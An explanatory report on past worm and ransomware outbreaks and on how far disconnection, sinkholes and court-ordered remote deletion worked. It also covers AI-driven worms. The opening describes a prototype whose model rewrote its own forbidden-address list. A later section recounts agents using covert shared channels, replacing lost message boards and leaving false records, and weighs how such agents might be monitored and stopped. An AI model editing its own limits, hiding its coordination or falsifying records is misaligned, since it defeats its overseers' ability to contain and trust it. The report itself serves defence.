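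Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a prototype worm that comes close to this case and tested it on a sealed network. A language model examines each target and works out how to attack it, so the worm has no fixed method. The model is small enough to run on one graphics processor. The worm runs it on infected machines that have one, and the other infected machines send their queries to those. In 15 runs of one week each, on a network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines, the worm spread to 20.4 machines on average.

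This is very slow next to Slammer. Growing from one machine to about 20 in a week takes a little over four doublings, or one every day and a half, although growth is uneven in such a small network. Defenders who can recognise an infected machine would have hours to isolate it, perhaps longer. The worm could spread faster or slower outside the laboratory. Only 44 percent of the prototype's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, and most of the others failed because the model wrote faulty code. The researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), expect this weakness to shrink as models improve. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, argues that real corporate networks are messier than a test network and harder to spread through.

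Recognising the infected machines may be the harder part. Code Red and Slammer were detectable because they contacted unused addresses at random, but a worm that studies its targets has less need to do this. Guan and colleagues chose not to hide their prototype's activity. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* lists detectable signatures among the possible defences but notes that they are an artefact of the proof of concept.

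Blocking a single port would close only one of this worm's many routes. Disconnecting the organisation from the internet would not disable it either, because it needs no outside controller or commercial AI service, but could deprive it of new information. The prototype used public security advisories to exploit three flaws published after its model's training ended. Cuts inside the network look more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that segmentation, isolating machines, revoking credentials and patching still break the worm's paths. Isolating the machines with graphics processors might be especially effective, since copies on other machines depend on them.

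The worm must not be able to undo the cut. According to Help Net Security, the prototype found a list of forbidden addresses in its own code and rewrote it without being instructed to. The researchers had also enforced its isolation in the software underneath the virtual machines. A firewall running on an infected computer is a weak barrier, and a separate switch or router is better, provided the worm has not stolen its passwords.

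Other research concerns worms that spread between AI agents through the files and messages the agents read. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that such a worm can spread without exploiting a flaw in a network protocol. Its messages can travel over the same channels as the agents' normal work, so blocking those channels would also block that work, just as blocking port 80 to stop Code Red would also block ordinary web traffic.

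*AgentWorm* (2026) projects how a worm might spread among AI agents that can be reinfected after defenders clean them. If each agent has five contacts per round of interaction and defenders clean 5 percent of infected agents per round, about 95 percent of agents end up infected, even when they run the most resistant AI model tested, which the attack compromised 40 percent of the time. The projection assumes that all agents mix evenly, which may not be true of real systems. By the same formula, defenders could make the outbreak die out by cleaning two-thirds of the infected agents every round. Cutting connections instead would mean reducing each agent's contacts from five per round to about one every eight rounds, which would end most of the work the agents do together.

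## The Morris worm and WannaCry, when the remedy travels over the network

The filters that stopped Slammer's flood of packets blocked only one port, so administrators could still read warnings and download Microsoft's patch. During the outbreaks of the Morris worm in 1988 and WannaCry in 2017, many organisations blocked far more traffic. This kept out some copies of the worms, but it also cut people off from warnings, repairs and, in WannaCry's case, a switch that made the program harmless.

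### How the Morris worm spread

The Morris worm began to spread on the evening of 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that its author had logged into from Cornell University. Within days, the New York Times named Robert T. Morris, a Cornell student, as the author. At the time, the internet connected about 60,000 computers, mainly for researchers. The worm could infect only VAX and Sun 3 computers running Berkeley-derived versions of the Unix operating system.

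*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes step by step how the worm spread. On each infected machine, it collected the names of other computers from the machine's files and then tried several ways into them. One was sendmail, the program that delivered email. Many administrators had left a debugging option available in sendmail, which let the worm send it commands in place of a recipient's address. Another was fingerd, a program that provided information about a computer's users. The worm sent fingerd 536 bytes when it had room for only 512, and the extra bytes overwrote part of the computer's memory and gave the worm control. The worm also guessed passwords and used lists of trusted machines whose users could log in without a password.

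Once inside, the worm sent over a short program in source code. The target's own compiler, which turns source code into a working program, had to process it before the rest of the worm could follow. Defenders could therefore block every route at once by simply renaming the compiler, which stopped the worm from installing itself.

The worm infected the same machines repeatedly until they had no capacity left for other work, though it destroyed no files. Copies were supposed to check whether another was already running, but one in seven never did. At Purdue University, where Spafford worked, the machines were so overloaded on Thursday morning that he could not read his email, which included a warning about the worm and a partial repair.

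### Universities and the military disconnect

*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes the outbreak as seen from MIT, where different groups responded differently. On Wednesday night, Media Lab staff worked out that the worm was arriving by email, so they shut down their mail and cut themselves off from the campus network. Network records show the lab's connection going down at 11:40 p.m. It was back by 3 a.m., but the lab still refused outside mail. At 3:10 a.m. Pascal Chesnais posted a notice there saying that this would continue until someone found a way of killing the worm and "telling everyone how to do it without using email". Later that morning he asked for the whole building to be isolated, and it stayed isolated until Friday afternoon.

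MIT's network group never cut the university's outside links, although Boston University cut its own. Staying connected meant that infected machines at MIT could go on attacking others elsewhere, but it also let MIT's programmers exchange findings with colleagues at other sites. By 5 a.m. on Friday they had reconstructed the worm's source code. Participants in a meeting the following week concluded that defenders had stopped the worm quickly almost entirely because of informal contacts among Unix experts, who were using the same network as the worm.

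At about 8 a.m. on Thursday, a graduate student at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science began switching off network equipment. People whose computers did not run Unix complained, since the worm could not infect those machines, and by late morning staff had restored the equipment and unplugged only the Unix machines. On Thursday night, programmers in another building wanted to know whether the worm was reporting to a Berkeley computer whose address they had found in its code. A machine at the laboratory held hundreds of megabytes of recorded traffic, but it was still off the network, so Tim Shepard, a graduate student, had to go back there to search the recordings. An hour or two later he called to say he had found no unusual traffic to that address. The worm did contain code for contacting the Berkeley machine, but a programming error kept it from working.

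The Defense Communications Agency made the largest cut at 11:30 a.m. on Thursday, when it closed the gateways between Milnet, the military's unclassified network, and Arpanet, the research network from which the internet had grown. The gateways stayed closed for 23 and a half hours. The worm had infected the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory about twelve hours before the cut, so the agency acted too late to keep it off military computers altogether.

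According to the agency's own account of the outbreak, summarised in GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), disconnecting was effective in the short run but made it harder to communicate about repairs. (GAO is the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.) Many sites compromised by leaving one or two computers connected so that staff could talk to other sites and study the worm.

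### How long the repairs took to arrive

Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had a partial remedy within 13 hours of the worm's release. Just before 6 a.m. on Thursday, Keith Bostic posted a patch for sendmail and advised administrators to rename the compiler. Spafford writes in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) that disconnections hampered the spread of this advice. His later chronology and the MIT account let readers follow individual messages.

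| Message, Thursday 3 November | What happened to it | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3:34 a.m., anonymous warning with three protective steps | Did not circulate for well over 24 hours | Overloaded networks and machines |
| 5:54 a.m., Berkeley's first patch and advice | Spafford read it at 8:18 a.m. | Overloaded machines at Purdue |
| 8:07 a.m., a Berkeley programmer's explanation of the fingerd attack | Colleagues did not read it for over 12 hours | None given |
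| 8:18 a.m., Spafford's forwarded warning | Reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m. | None given |
| 6 p.m., Purdue's explanation of the fingerd attack | Never left Purdue | Mail software error |
| 7:19 p.m., patches for sendmail and fingerd | Many sites got them the next day | Corruption in transit |

The most damaging loss was the anonymous warning that Andy Sudduth of Harvard sent after Morris telephoned him. In it, Sudduth told administrators to switch off or repair fingerd. Most defenders did not yet know that the worm used fingerd. Purdue patched sendmail, then found its machines infected again that afternoon. A usable description of the fingerd attack did not reach Spafford's mailing list until 7:37 p.m., 16 hours after Sudduth sent his warning.

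Eichin and Rochlis write that Sudduth's message was held for 20 hours on one mail relay and took another 6 to reach MIT. The time stamps they reproduce imply a much longer delay. The relay received the message early on Thursday, and the next computer received it nearly 47 hours later, at 11:23 p.m. Pacific time on Friday. It reached MIT on Saturday morning, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it. The shorter figures seem to come from subtracting the clock times without allowing for the changes in date and time zone.

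None of the causes in the table is a disconnection. Closed links may have caused some of the delay to Spafford's forwarded warning, and a site that had unplugged itself could not receive any of these messages by email. Spafford and GAO both say that disconnection slowed the repairs, but neither measured by how much. The best-documented delays came from overloaded machines and faulty or unread mail, so leaving every link open would not have delivered the remedies promptly. If the cuts reduced the worm's traffic, they may even have helped some messages get through.

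How sensible each disconnection seems depends on which remedies were available at the time. At 11:40 p.m. on Wednesday, the Media Lab knew that the worm came through the mail system, and nobody had published a remedy, so there was little to lose by disconnecting for the night. By 6 a.m. on Thursday, an administrator who had received the first published remedy and renamed the compiler could have stayed connected in reasonable safety. That advice had been public for more than five hours when the Defense Communications Agency closed the Milnet gateways at 11:30 a.m., although anyone who had applied only the sendmail patch was still exposed. Berkeley published patches for both flaws that evening. From then on, Milnet sites that still needed the patches would have been better off with the gateways open.

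Most machines were back on the internet by Tuesday 8 November, but some sites were still disconnected more than three weeks after the outbreak because their staff doubted that their systems were secure. What experts had learned about the worm might have reassured them, but much of it was circulating in online newsgroups and mailing lists.

Later that month the agency cut the links between the two networks again, this time because of a human intruder. It described the disconnection as a "test", which, according to Spafford, added to two days of confusion and rumour. People on either side could not easily tell whether the cause was a new attack, a fault or an exercise.

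### Where the figure of 6,000 machines came from

Accounts of the Morris worm often say that it infected 6,000 computers. The number comes from a television interview at MIT on the Thursday evening. Two MIT officials told the crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected an estimated 10 percent of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis, whose colleagues supplied the estimate, call the infection rate "a pure guess". Reporters applied the 10 percent to the whole internet, and some presented the resulting 6,000 as a minimum.

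MIT was not typical of the internet, because the share of VAX and Sun 3 machines with the software the worm needed varied from site to site. GAO reports that a Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the internet estimated between 1,000 and 3,000 infections. Spafford's 1991 paper estimates that less than 5 percent of machines were infected, which is fewer than 3,000 on a network of 60,000. Both figures are estimates, and an online survey could miss sites that had disconnected. According to a report from the time, the worm reached most of Stanford's Unix machines, and a figure of about 2,500 appears beside that statement. If 2,500 was the number of Unix machines on the campus, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infections, and the bottom of the Harvard range is too low. No organisation was responsible for collecting the numbers, and GAO found no official estimate, so the evidence supports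 nothing more precise than "probably a few thousand" infections.

### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry combined a worm with ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. On 12 May 2017 it spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files. Microsoft had released a patch for supported versions of Windows in March.

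The program contained a kill switch, which worked as follows:

1. A copy of WannaCry arrived on a computer and started running.
2. Before locking anything, it tried to contact one particular web address.
3. If the address answered, the program stopped, without locking files or spreading further.
4. If there was no answer, the program locked the computer's files and looked for other machines to infect.

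At first nothing was at that address, so every copy went on to the fourth step. A security researcher then registered the address and set up a server to answer. After that, any new copy that could reach the address stopped at the third step. Files that WannaCry had already locked stayed locked.

The check could not tell an address that did not exist from one the computer could not reach. Suppose a hospital disconnects from the internet but leaves its internal network running, with one infected laptop on it. The laptop gets no answer, locks its own files and infects the next machine, which gets no answer either. If the hospital had stayed connected to the internet, new copies would have stopped once the researcher's server was answering. A security team could do the same damage by blocking only that address, a natural reaction to seeing malicious software contact it.

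A computer is safe if no infected machine can reach it, even if it can't reach the kill switch. Computers are at risk when an organization cuts its internet connection but leaves its internal network running, or when it connects an isolated computer to an infected internal network before restoring that computer's internet access.

### England's health service

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that WannaCry infected 34 of the 236 trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS) and locked staff out of their devices. Trusts are the separate organisations that run the hospitals, ambulances and mental health services. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but were not counted as infected, although some had a few infected devices. WannaCry also infected 603 other organisations, nearly all of them general practitioners' surgeries.

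The 46 trusts had trouble for several reasons. Some had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because no central advice had reached them in time. Some had disconnected from N3, the broadband network that linked all NHS sites in England. Others had shut nothing down but relied on records or test results from an infected trust that had switched its systems off. Staff used pen and paper to give out medication and keep records, which they later had to type in.

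Both infection and isolation disrupted the use of medical equipment. NHS England, which led the response, counted 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the total. This excludes scanners and laboratory machines that staff disconnected to protect them. A disconnected scanner might still work, but it could not send its images to a doctor in another part of the hospital.

NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number, including follow-up appointments, at 19,494. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had them cancelled. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere, and two were still doing so the following Tuesday. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. Nobody can say how many cancellations resulted from precautionary shutdowns, because the figures do not separate these from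 cancellations caused by the worm itself. The number of disrupted trusts is also a poor guide to the effect of the shutdowns, because it counts a trust that lost email for an afternoon the same as one that lost its patient records for days.

The kill switch seems to have spared many organisations. Between 15 May and mid-September, officials found 92 more organisations, including 21 trusts, whose systems had tried to contact WannaCry's web address but whose staff had not been locked out. Some were probably infected after the researcher acted. Others may have contacted the address as part of their own security work, and NHS England does not know how many fall into each group. The server at that address was a sinkhole, which defenders use to receive traffic from infected machines, but it could not record machines without internet access.

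### The case for disconnecting early

The table below is meant to help assess a trust's decision to disconnect on the Friday afternoon. The times come from the National Audit Office, and the last column is a judgement about what a trust could have worked out at each point.

| Time on 12 May | Event | What a trust could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Late morning | The first trusts report problems | Computers are locking, for reasons that are still unclear |
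| 1:06 p.m. | NHS England's emergency team first hears of the attack | Perhaps that other trusts have the same trouble |
| 4 p.m. | NHS England declares a major incident | The attack is national |
| 6:45 p.m. | NHS England decides to lead the response | Which body to report to |
| Evening | The researcher activates the kill switch | Internet access now protects machines, if the news gets through |

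An internet connection gave no protection against WannaCry until the evening, when the kill switch began working. A trust that disconnected at 2 p.m. lost access to the switch, but nobody in the NHS could have known about it then. Disconnecting also closed a route for infection, since WannaCry spread through N3 as well as the wider internet. Most worms have no kill switch, so staying online in the hope of one would usually be the wrong choice.

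About 5 percent of NHS computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped releasing patches. It issued one for this flaw only after the attack had begun. According to the National Audit Office, trusts could not have protected their XP machines without isolating them from the network. The same was true of some scanners with XP built in, which hospitals could not update themselves.

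This argument is weaker for the rest of the NHS's computers. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which had a patch, and NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April. A trust that was sure its machines had the patch could have stayed online, but few could have been sure. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. It also found that trusts generally overestimated how ready they were.

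A more limited disconnection would have kept the worm out. NHS Digital told the auditors that properly managed internet-facing firewalls would have guarded organisations against infection, whether or not they had patched their systems. A firewall that blocked file-sharing connections from outside could have left email and web access running, along with access to the kill switch. NHS Digital found no case of WannaCry spreading through the NHS email system, so switching off email turned out to give no protection against it. Staff could not have known this at midday on the Friday, and it was reasonable to suspect email because the Morris worm had used a mail program to spread.

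By Friday night, trusts that still had infected machines on an internal network had become safer with access to the researcher's address than without it. The danger of being cut off from this kill switch is inferred from the program's design, as the auditors report no trust that lost machines for that reason. It would have been greatest for trusts that disconnected from the internet, kept their internal networks running and heard nothing more.

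### Telephones and WhatsApp

Those same trusts had difficulty getting the news. Many could not exchange email with the national bodies, because of the infection or because they had shut email down themselves. Some staff reported the attack to the local police because they did not know who else to tell. Managers at NHS Improvement, which oversaw trusts, phoned the trusts' chief executives, and front-line staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. WhatsApp was not an official channel, but trusts and national bodies told the auditors that it worked well. NHS Digital also sent 54 people to hospitals to help in person.

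Email remained unreliable for some trusts through the weekend. On Sunday 14 May, NHS England and NHS Digital wrote to every trust advising against paying the ransom, but the messages did not always arrive. Officials feared a new wave of infections when surgeries opened on Monday, so patching continued in the meantime. By Sunday evening, 44 percent of general practices had applied the necessary patches.

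After the Morris worm, when many administrators learned of the outbreak from newspapers or television, Spafford called for ways to distribute information outside the network. Two US agencies responded in 1989 with plans for backup message systems in case internet email failed. The NHS had a national plan for cyberattacks in 2017 but had never tested it locally, and its staff had to improvise, as staff in Ireland's health service did four years later. A paper phone list and one clean, closely watched computer with internet access would have let a disconnected hospital learn about the patch and the kill switch while the rest of its network stayed offline.

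## Conficker and PlugX, where defenders took over the command channel

Defenders can leave infected machines connected and take over the address they report to, much as one researcher did with WannaCry's kill switch. They did this on a large scale against the worms Conficker, starting in 2009, and PlugX, starting in 2023. The owners of infected machines kept their internet access, but the machines' requests for instructions went to sinkholes, which are servers the defenders controlled. The sinkholes let defenders see infections around the world. Removing the worms was much harder, and largely failed in Conficker's case.

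### Conficker's daily lists

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it exploited. Sensors at the research institute SRI International had been recording break-in attempts from about 3,000 infected computers an hour, mostly because of older malware. Within 15 hours the figure rose to 115,000, doubling about every three hours. These numbers appear in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security of the volunteers who fought the worm. The study draws on interviews with 15 of those volunteers, who also reviewed the draft, so its conclusions partly reflect their own views.

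Conficker built a botnet, a group of infected machines under one controller's command. If every machine contacts the same fixed address, defenders can disable the botnet by seizing that address. Conficker's author avoided this weakness by having each machine calculate a new list of 250 web addresses every day. The author needed to register only one of them to send new instructions, so defenders had to block all 250. But researchers soon worked out the calculation and could produce the lists in advance.

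In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had tried the same approach against the spam botnet Srizbi. FireEye registered the addresses for about two weeks but couldn't sustain the cost, and the botnet's authors regained control. The Conficker Working Group, which went public on 12 February 2009, shared the work among Microsoft, researchers and the registries that manage domain names. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees. By the day of the announcement, the group had registered every Conficker address for the next ten days.

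The Rendon Group describes how the author responded with new versions.

| Version | First seen | Web addresses per day | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | – |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | Also spread through USB drives and weak passwords |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | 250 | Could receive updates without using a listed address |
| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000, of which each machine tried 500 | Direct links between infected machines |
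| E | 7 April 2009 | – | Installed other criminals' software on version C machines |

The group needed near-perfect accuracy. In March it failed to register two or three addresses (the study gives both numbers) and, partly as a result, nearly a million machines moved from the older versions to version C. The group then had less than three weeks to arrange blocks in more than 100 countries before version C started using its longer list on 1 April.

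A single missed address would have helped the author less under version C than before. Machines with versions A and B worked through all 250 addresses, so one missed address could update every infected machine that was online that day. Under version C, one missed address would reach only

500 / 50,000 = 1 percent

of the machines. To reach half of them in a day through web addresses alone, the author would have needed about 69 unblocked addresses, because 0.99^69 is roughly 0.5.

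The direct links made the list much less important. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) explains that version C machines found one another by scanning the network and could pass new code directly into a running copy. In principle, one updated machine could start updating the rest. On 1 April the group blocked all the addresses, but six days later Conficker's author used the direct links to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on version C machines. The group counts keeping the author from controlling the botnet as its biggest success. This is fair for the millions of machines that still ran versions A and B, but the author could still reach version C machines.

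The blocks also affected bystanders, since some of the calculated addresses belonged to real websites. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it to one of the group's sinkholes before 13 March, when millions of infected machines were due to contact it. The group also took down a few legitimate sites by mistake but soon returned them to their owners.

### Millions of machines counted, few cleaned

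The group collected its sinkhole data at Georgia Tech, which competing companies accepted as neutral. A year after the worm's release, the data showed versions A and B at about six million internet addresses. Estimates of the number of computers behind those addresses ranged from five to thirteen million. Sinkholes can undercount because an office full of computers may share one address, and they can overcount because a home laptop may use a different address every week.

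Defenders could receive requests from Conficker-infected machines through the sinkholes, but they could not send the worm a stop command. According to the security company Symantec, the worm's creators expected someone to try to steal the botnet, so they made each copy check orders for a cryptographic signature that only their secret key could produce.

Owners therefore had to clean their own machines. Version C made this difficult by blocking antivirus websites, switching off automatic updates and disabling Windows' safe mode. In May 2009 the worm was still infecting about 50,000 machines a day, including some that owners had already cleaned. Members of the group told The Rendon Group that the cleaning effort was an "absolute failure", and one thought they should never have attempted it. Several said that contact with internet providers had been haphazard, although the providers could have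 identified infected customers from the sinkhole records.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines still had Conficker six years later, although its controllers had abandoned it. Several countries had by then set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the study found no evidence that these had any effect on Conficker (The Register, 2015). Differences between countries, such as how many people used unlicensed software, explained much more of the variation in infection rates.

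Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may not have bothered with cleanup because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. If so, taking over the command channel made cleanup less likely. The machines left infected were still open to other attackers. About 284,000 of them also carried GameOver Zeus, another botnet program, according to The Register.

### An address that cost $7

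PlugX lets an attacker run commands and copy files on someone else's computer. Groups linked to China have used it since at least 2008. One version, which seems to date from July 2020, also spreads through USB drives. It hides the owner's files in a folder on the drive and puts a shortcut in their place. Clicking the shortcut starts the worm, which then opens the folder so nothing seems wrong. On an infected computer, the worm copies itself to any other drive plugged into it. It also copies certain documents to the drive to get them out of networks with no internet connection.

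Szappanos, in *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, described outbreaks in countries as far apart as Papua New Guinea and Ghana, and identified a control server whose address was written into the worm. By September 2023 the server no longer answered, and researchers at the French security firm Sekoia took over the address for $7. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that it received about 1,000 requests a second. The researchers had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record. Over six months they recorded more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries, but only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. The daily figure is probably the better guide to how many infections were active, because many machines would have changed address over six months.

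PlugX did not check for a signature. It encrypted its messages with a two-part key, but one part was in the program and the controller supplied the other. Whoever held the address could therefore command the machines. This made remote cleaning possible, but a criminal could also have bought the botnet for $7. Aimé and Meslay cited this danger as a reason to clean the machines rather than just hold the address.

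They developed two methods. The first used PlugX's own delete command, which was the same for every machine and needed only one reply from the server, but it left any infected USB drive infected. The second took six replies and installed a small cleaning program that could also disinfect a USB drive if it was plugged in at the time. The program would have moved the owner's files back to their normal place and deleted the documents that PlugX had collected. Aimé and Meslay call the second method "very intrusive", and the later operations mainly used the first.

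### Deletion by court order

Sekoia left the decision to national authorities because deleting software from other people's computers raised legal difficulties. The Paris prosecutor's office launched the French-led operation on 18 July 2024, ten months after Sekoia had taken over the address. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the first hundred or so victims to benefit were in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria.

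Sekoia built a website where each country could choose which of its networks to clean. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for records of infected machines, 22 showed interest in cleaning them remotely, and ten went ahead. The campaign sent 59,475 delete commands to 5,539 internet addresses, or almost eleven per address. Some addresses probably covered many computers, and some computers may have been reinfected. Sekoia said the number of addresses was small because the worst-affected countries had not asked for cleaning and some others had selected only certain networks.

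The FBI ran the American part with the French police, who controlled the server. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure Warrant* sets out the procedure:

1. An infected computer contacted the server.
2. The server asked the computer for its internet address.
3. If the address was in the United States, the server sent the delete command.
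4. PlugX removed its files and the settings that started it with Windows, then stopped.
5. A temporary script deleted the program, its folder and finally itself.

The legal basis was Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. It lets a judge in one federal district authorise remote searches in others if the case concerns unlawful damage to computers and the affected machines are in five or more districts. The US Department of Justice (2021) had relied on the same rule when it asked a court in Texas to let FBI agents remove intruders' tools from Microsoft Exchange email servers.

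A court in Pennsylvania issued nine successive PlugX warrants, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. By then the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware Used by China-Backed Hackers*. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but dividing the first figure by the second wouldn't give a success rate, because one machine may have used many addresses.

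### Machines off the network

The delete command could reach a computer only when that computer contacted the server, so it could not reach unplugged USB drives or machines on isolated networks. Disconnecting an infected computer normally protects others, but it also prevents remote cleaning. With PlugX, that protection is incomplete because people can still carry the worm between disconnected machines on a USB drive. Aimé and Meslay call the worm "nearly unstoppable" for this reason.

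FBI records suggest that infected machines kept coming online during the operation. By mid-December 2024, agents had been sending the delete command for more than three months and reported a "consistent rate of disinfection". If the same machines had been online throughout, most would have received the command early and the rate would have dropped. Some owners may have rarely switched their computers on, and USB drives may have infected new machines or reinfected clean ones.

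Disconnection also makes sinkhole figures harder to interpret. If the number of machines reporting falls by half, owners may have cleaned the missing machines or unplugged them with the worm still on the disk. An organisation that closes its internet border disappears from the outside sinkhole. It could keep some of this information by running its own internal sinkhole, so that infected computers contact a local server and staff can see which ones to isolate. This would work for Conficker's listed addresses or PlugX's fixed one, because defenders knew those addresses.

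### Objections to watching and to remote cleaning

Taking over the command channel does not stop a worm from spreading. Conficker kept infecting machines after the group had blocked its addresses, and PlugX kept copying itself to USB drives during the ten months before the first French deletions. Sekoia also held only one of the four known control addresses for the USB version. The argument for accepting this is that disconnecting the infected machines would have done far more harm than letting the worms spread. Owners of at least five million computers would have lost internet access because of Conficker, which mostly sat idle and used little of their bandwidth. Without orders from a controller, these worms were also doing relatively little harm that disconnection could have prevented.

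Watching a botnet through a sinkhole can also make a later cut much smaller. If twenty of a company's computers are infected, the sinkhole can show which ones, and the company can isolate those while everyone else keeps working. Sinkholes were useful for managing the Conficker botnet once it existed, but they came too late to keep it small. In November 2008 the worm was doubling roughly every three hours, and the group did not start coordinated blocking until more than two months later, by which time there were millions of infections.

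A mistake in a remote command could damage thousands of machines at once. The FBI tested PlugX's delete command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions. Testing reduces the risk but can't cover every computer, and a hospital scanner may react differently from an office laptop. The more thorough cleaning method would also have erased the documents PlugX had collected on a USB drive, evidence that might have shown the owner what the attackers were after.

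The FBI didn't tell owners before it removed PlugX from their computers, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. The affidavit argued that publicity would give the attackers time to change the program. Owners were to be told afterwards, through their internet providers. The alternative is to tell owners and let them clean their own machines. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, offers network operators the PlugX data for this purpose, as Senki's *PlugX Infections* describes. The experience with Conficker is discouraging for that approach, since nearly a million machines were still infected after years of notices and national help centres. When owners are unlikely to act, a narrow, tested delete command approved by a judge seems the better choice, though the case for it is weaker for equipment that people's safety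 depends on.

Jurisdiction is harder to settle. The FBI chose its targets by internet address, which reveals a computer's location only "within limits", according to the affidavit. A traveller or someone using a relay service could appear to be in the wrong country. The French arrangement let each government decide whether to clean the computers on its own networks. No country's computers were cleaned without its government's consent, but those in most of the affected countries were left infected.

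### An AI agent with no fixed address

PlugX was unusually easy to take over. It accepted commands from whoever controlled one fixed address, it had a command to delete itself, and it could not change any of this on its own. An AI agent may have none of these weaknesses.

An AI-driven worm may not need a controller. The prototype worm that Guan and colleagues built has no outside address for defenders to seize. But if defenders secretly controlled one of the infected machines that run its language model, they might see some of the queries from other infected machines and learn which machines sent them. This would be the closest equivalent of a sinkhole, though it would reveal only some of the infected machines.

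OpenAI's agents used shared channels in July 2026, including the dataset on Hugging Face's own site where they left instructions. If Hugging Face had found the dataset in time, it could have watched which machines read it. But the agents had already replaced one lost message board, so a captured channel might not have stayed useful for long. Conficker's author also adapted, releasing version B++ four days after the working group's announcement. But existing copies of the worm needed new code from the author to adapt, while an agent can look for a new route on its own.

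A stop command also might not work on an AI agent. PlugX deleted itself because the command triggered code inside the program, but a language model may ignore a message telling it to stop. Defenders would need control over something the agent can't run without, such as the computer it runs on or the service that provides the model. In July 2026, OpenAI had that control but Hugging Face did not.

Finally, an agent may notice that someone is watching. Even Conficker's version B avoided addresses linked to security researchers, and the FBI kept its warrants secret to avoid alerting PlugX's operators. An agent could stay quiet, move to another channel or leave false records, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Defenders who watch an agent would therefore need records that it can't alter, such as traffic captured by separate equipment, and a way to cut the connection within minutes.

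## Ireland's health service, Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover after switching systems off

On 14 May 2021, ransomware struck Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services. Staff could see almost nothing of what the intruders were doing and had no quick way to isolate part of the network, so they switched everything off. The HSE and the bodies it funds had about 130,000 staff at some 4,000 locations, and the HSE took more than four months to restore nearly all its systems. Its board commissioned a review from the accounting firm PwC, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which reconstructs the shutdown and the recovery. PwC interviewed more than 190 people, but it took its technical findings from the HSE's outside investigators and did not repeat their analysis.

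### Eight weeks of warnings

The attackers got in on 18 March, when a member of staff opened an infected spreadsheet sent by email. They moved between machines by hand, using administrator accounts they had taken over, and compromised 180 systems. Their ransomware, Conti, did not spread by itself as WannaCry had. Disconnection can do more against such attackers than against a worm, because they can't reach new machines once they lose access. Copies of the ransomware that are already running may still go on locking files.

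Antivirus software on the first infected machine detected two common attack tools on 31 March, but the HSE had set the software to monitor rather than block. On 12 May, a hospital on the same network warned the HSE of suspicious activity that seemed to come from the HSE. HSE staff traced the addresses to two of their own servers, but on 13 May they concluded that the hospital was the source. That day, the HSE's security supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the security team asked colleagues to restart servers.

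PwC does not name the hospital, but *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, identifies it as Beaumont Hospital in Dublin. Beaumont had called in outside investigators, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall rules, and it escaped the encryption. The same attackers had entered the Department of Health's network, but the department installed software on most of its machines that could recognise and block malicious behaviour. The software stopped the ransomware almost everywhere in the department. PwC thinks the HSE would probably have avoided widespread encryption if it had responded similarly.

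### The decision at 5:10 a.m.

The attackers launched the ransomware at about 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May. The first hospital reported a problem at 2:50, and at 4:36 staff found that servers in the HSE's data centre were being encrypted. At 5:10 network specialists decided on a conference call to cut all internal and external connections of the National Healthcare Network, which joins the HSE to hospitals and community services. By 10 a.m. the HSE was also switching off all its systems.

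By the time of the call, the ransomware had been running for more than four hours. HSE managers told PwC that it encrypted 80 percent of the IT environment. The outside investigators found evidence of encryption on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. They considered these counts a minimum because staff had restored or rebuilt some machines before anyone could examine them. The HSE managed about 4,500 servers and 70,000 other devices, so the counts equal roughly 62 percent of its servers and 5 percent of its other devices, although some of the encrypted machines belonged to hospitals with their own IT departments. The managers' 80 percent may refer to servers, or to the services that depended on them. It can't refer to all computers unless the investigators missed more than 50,000.

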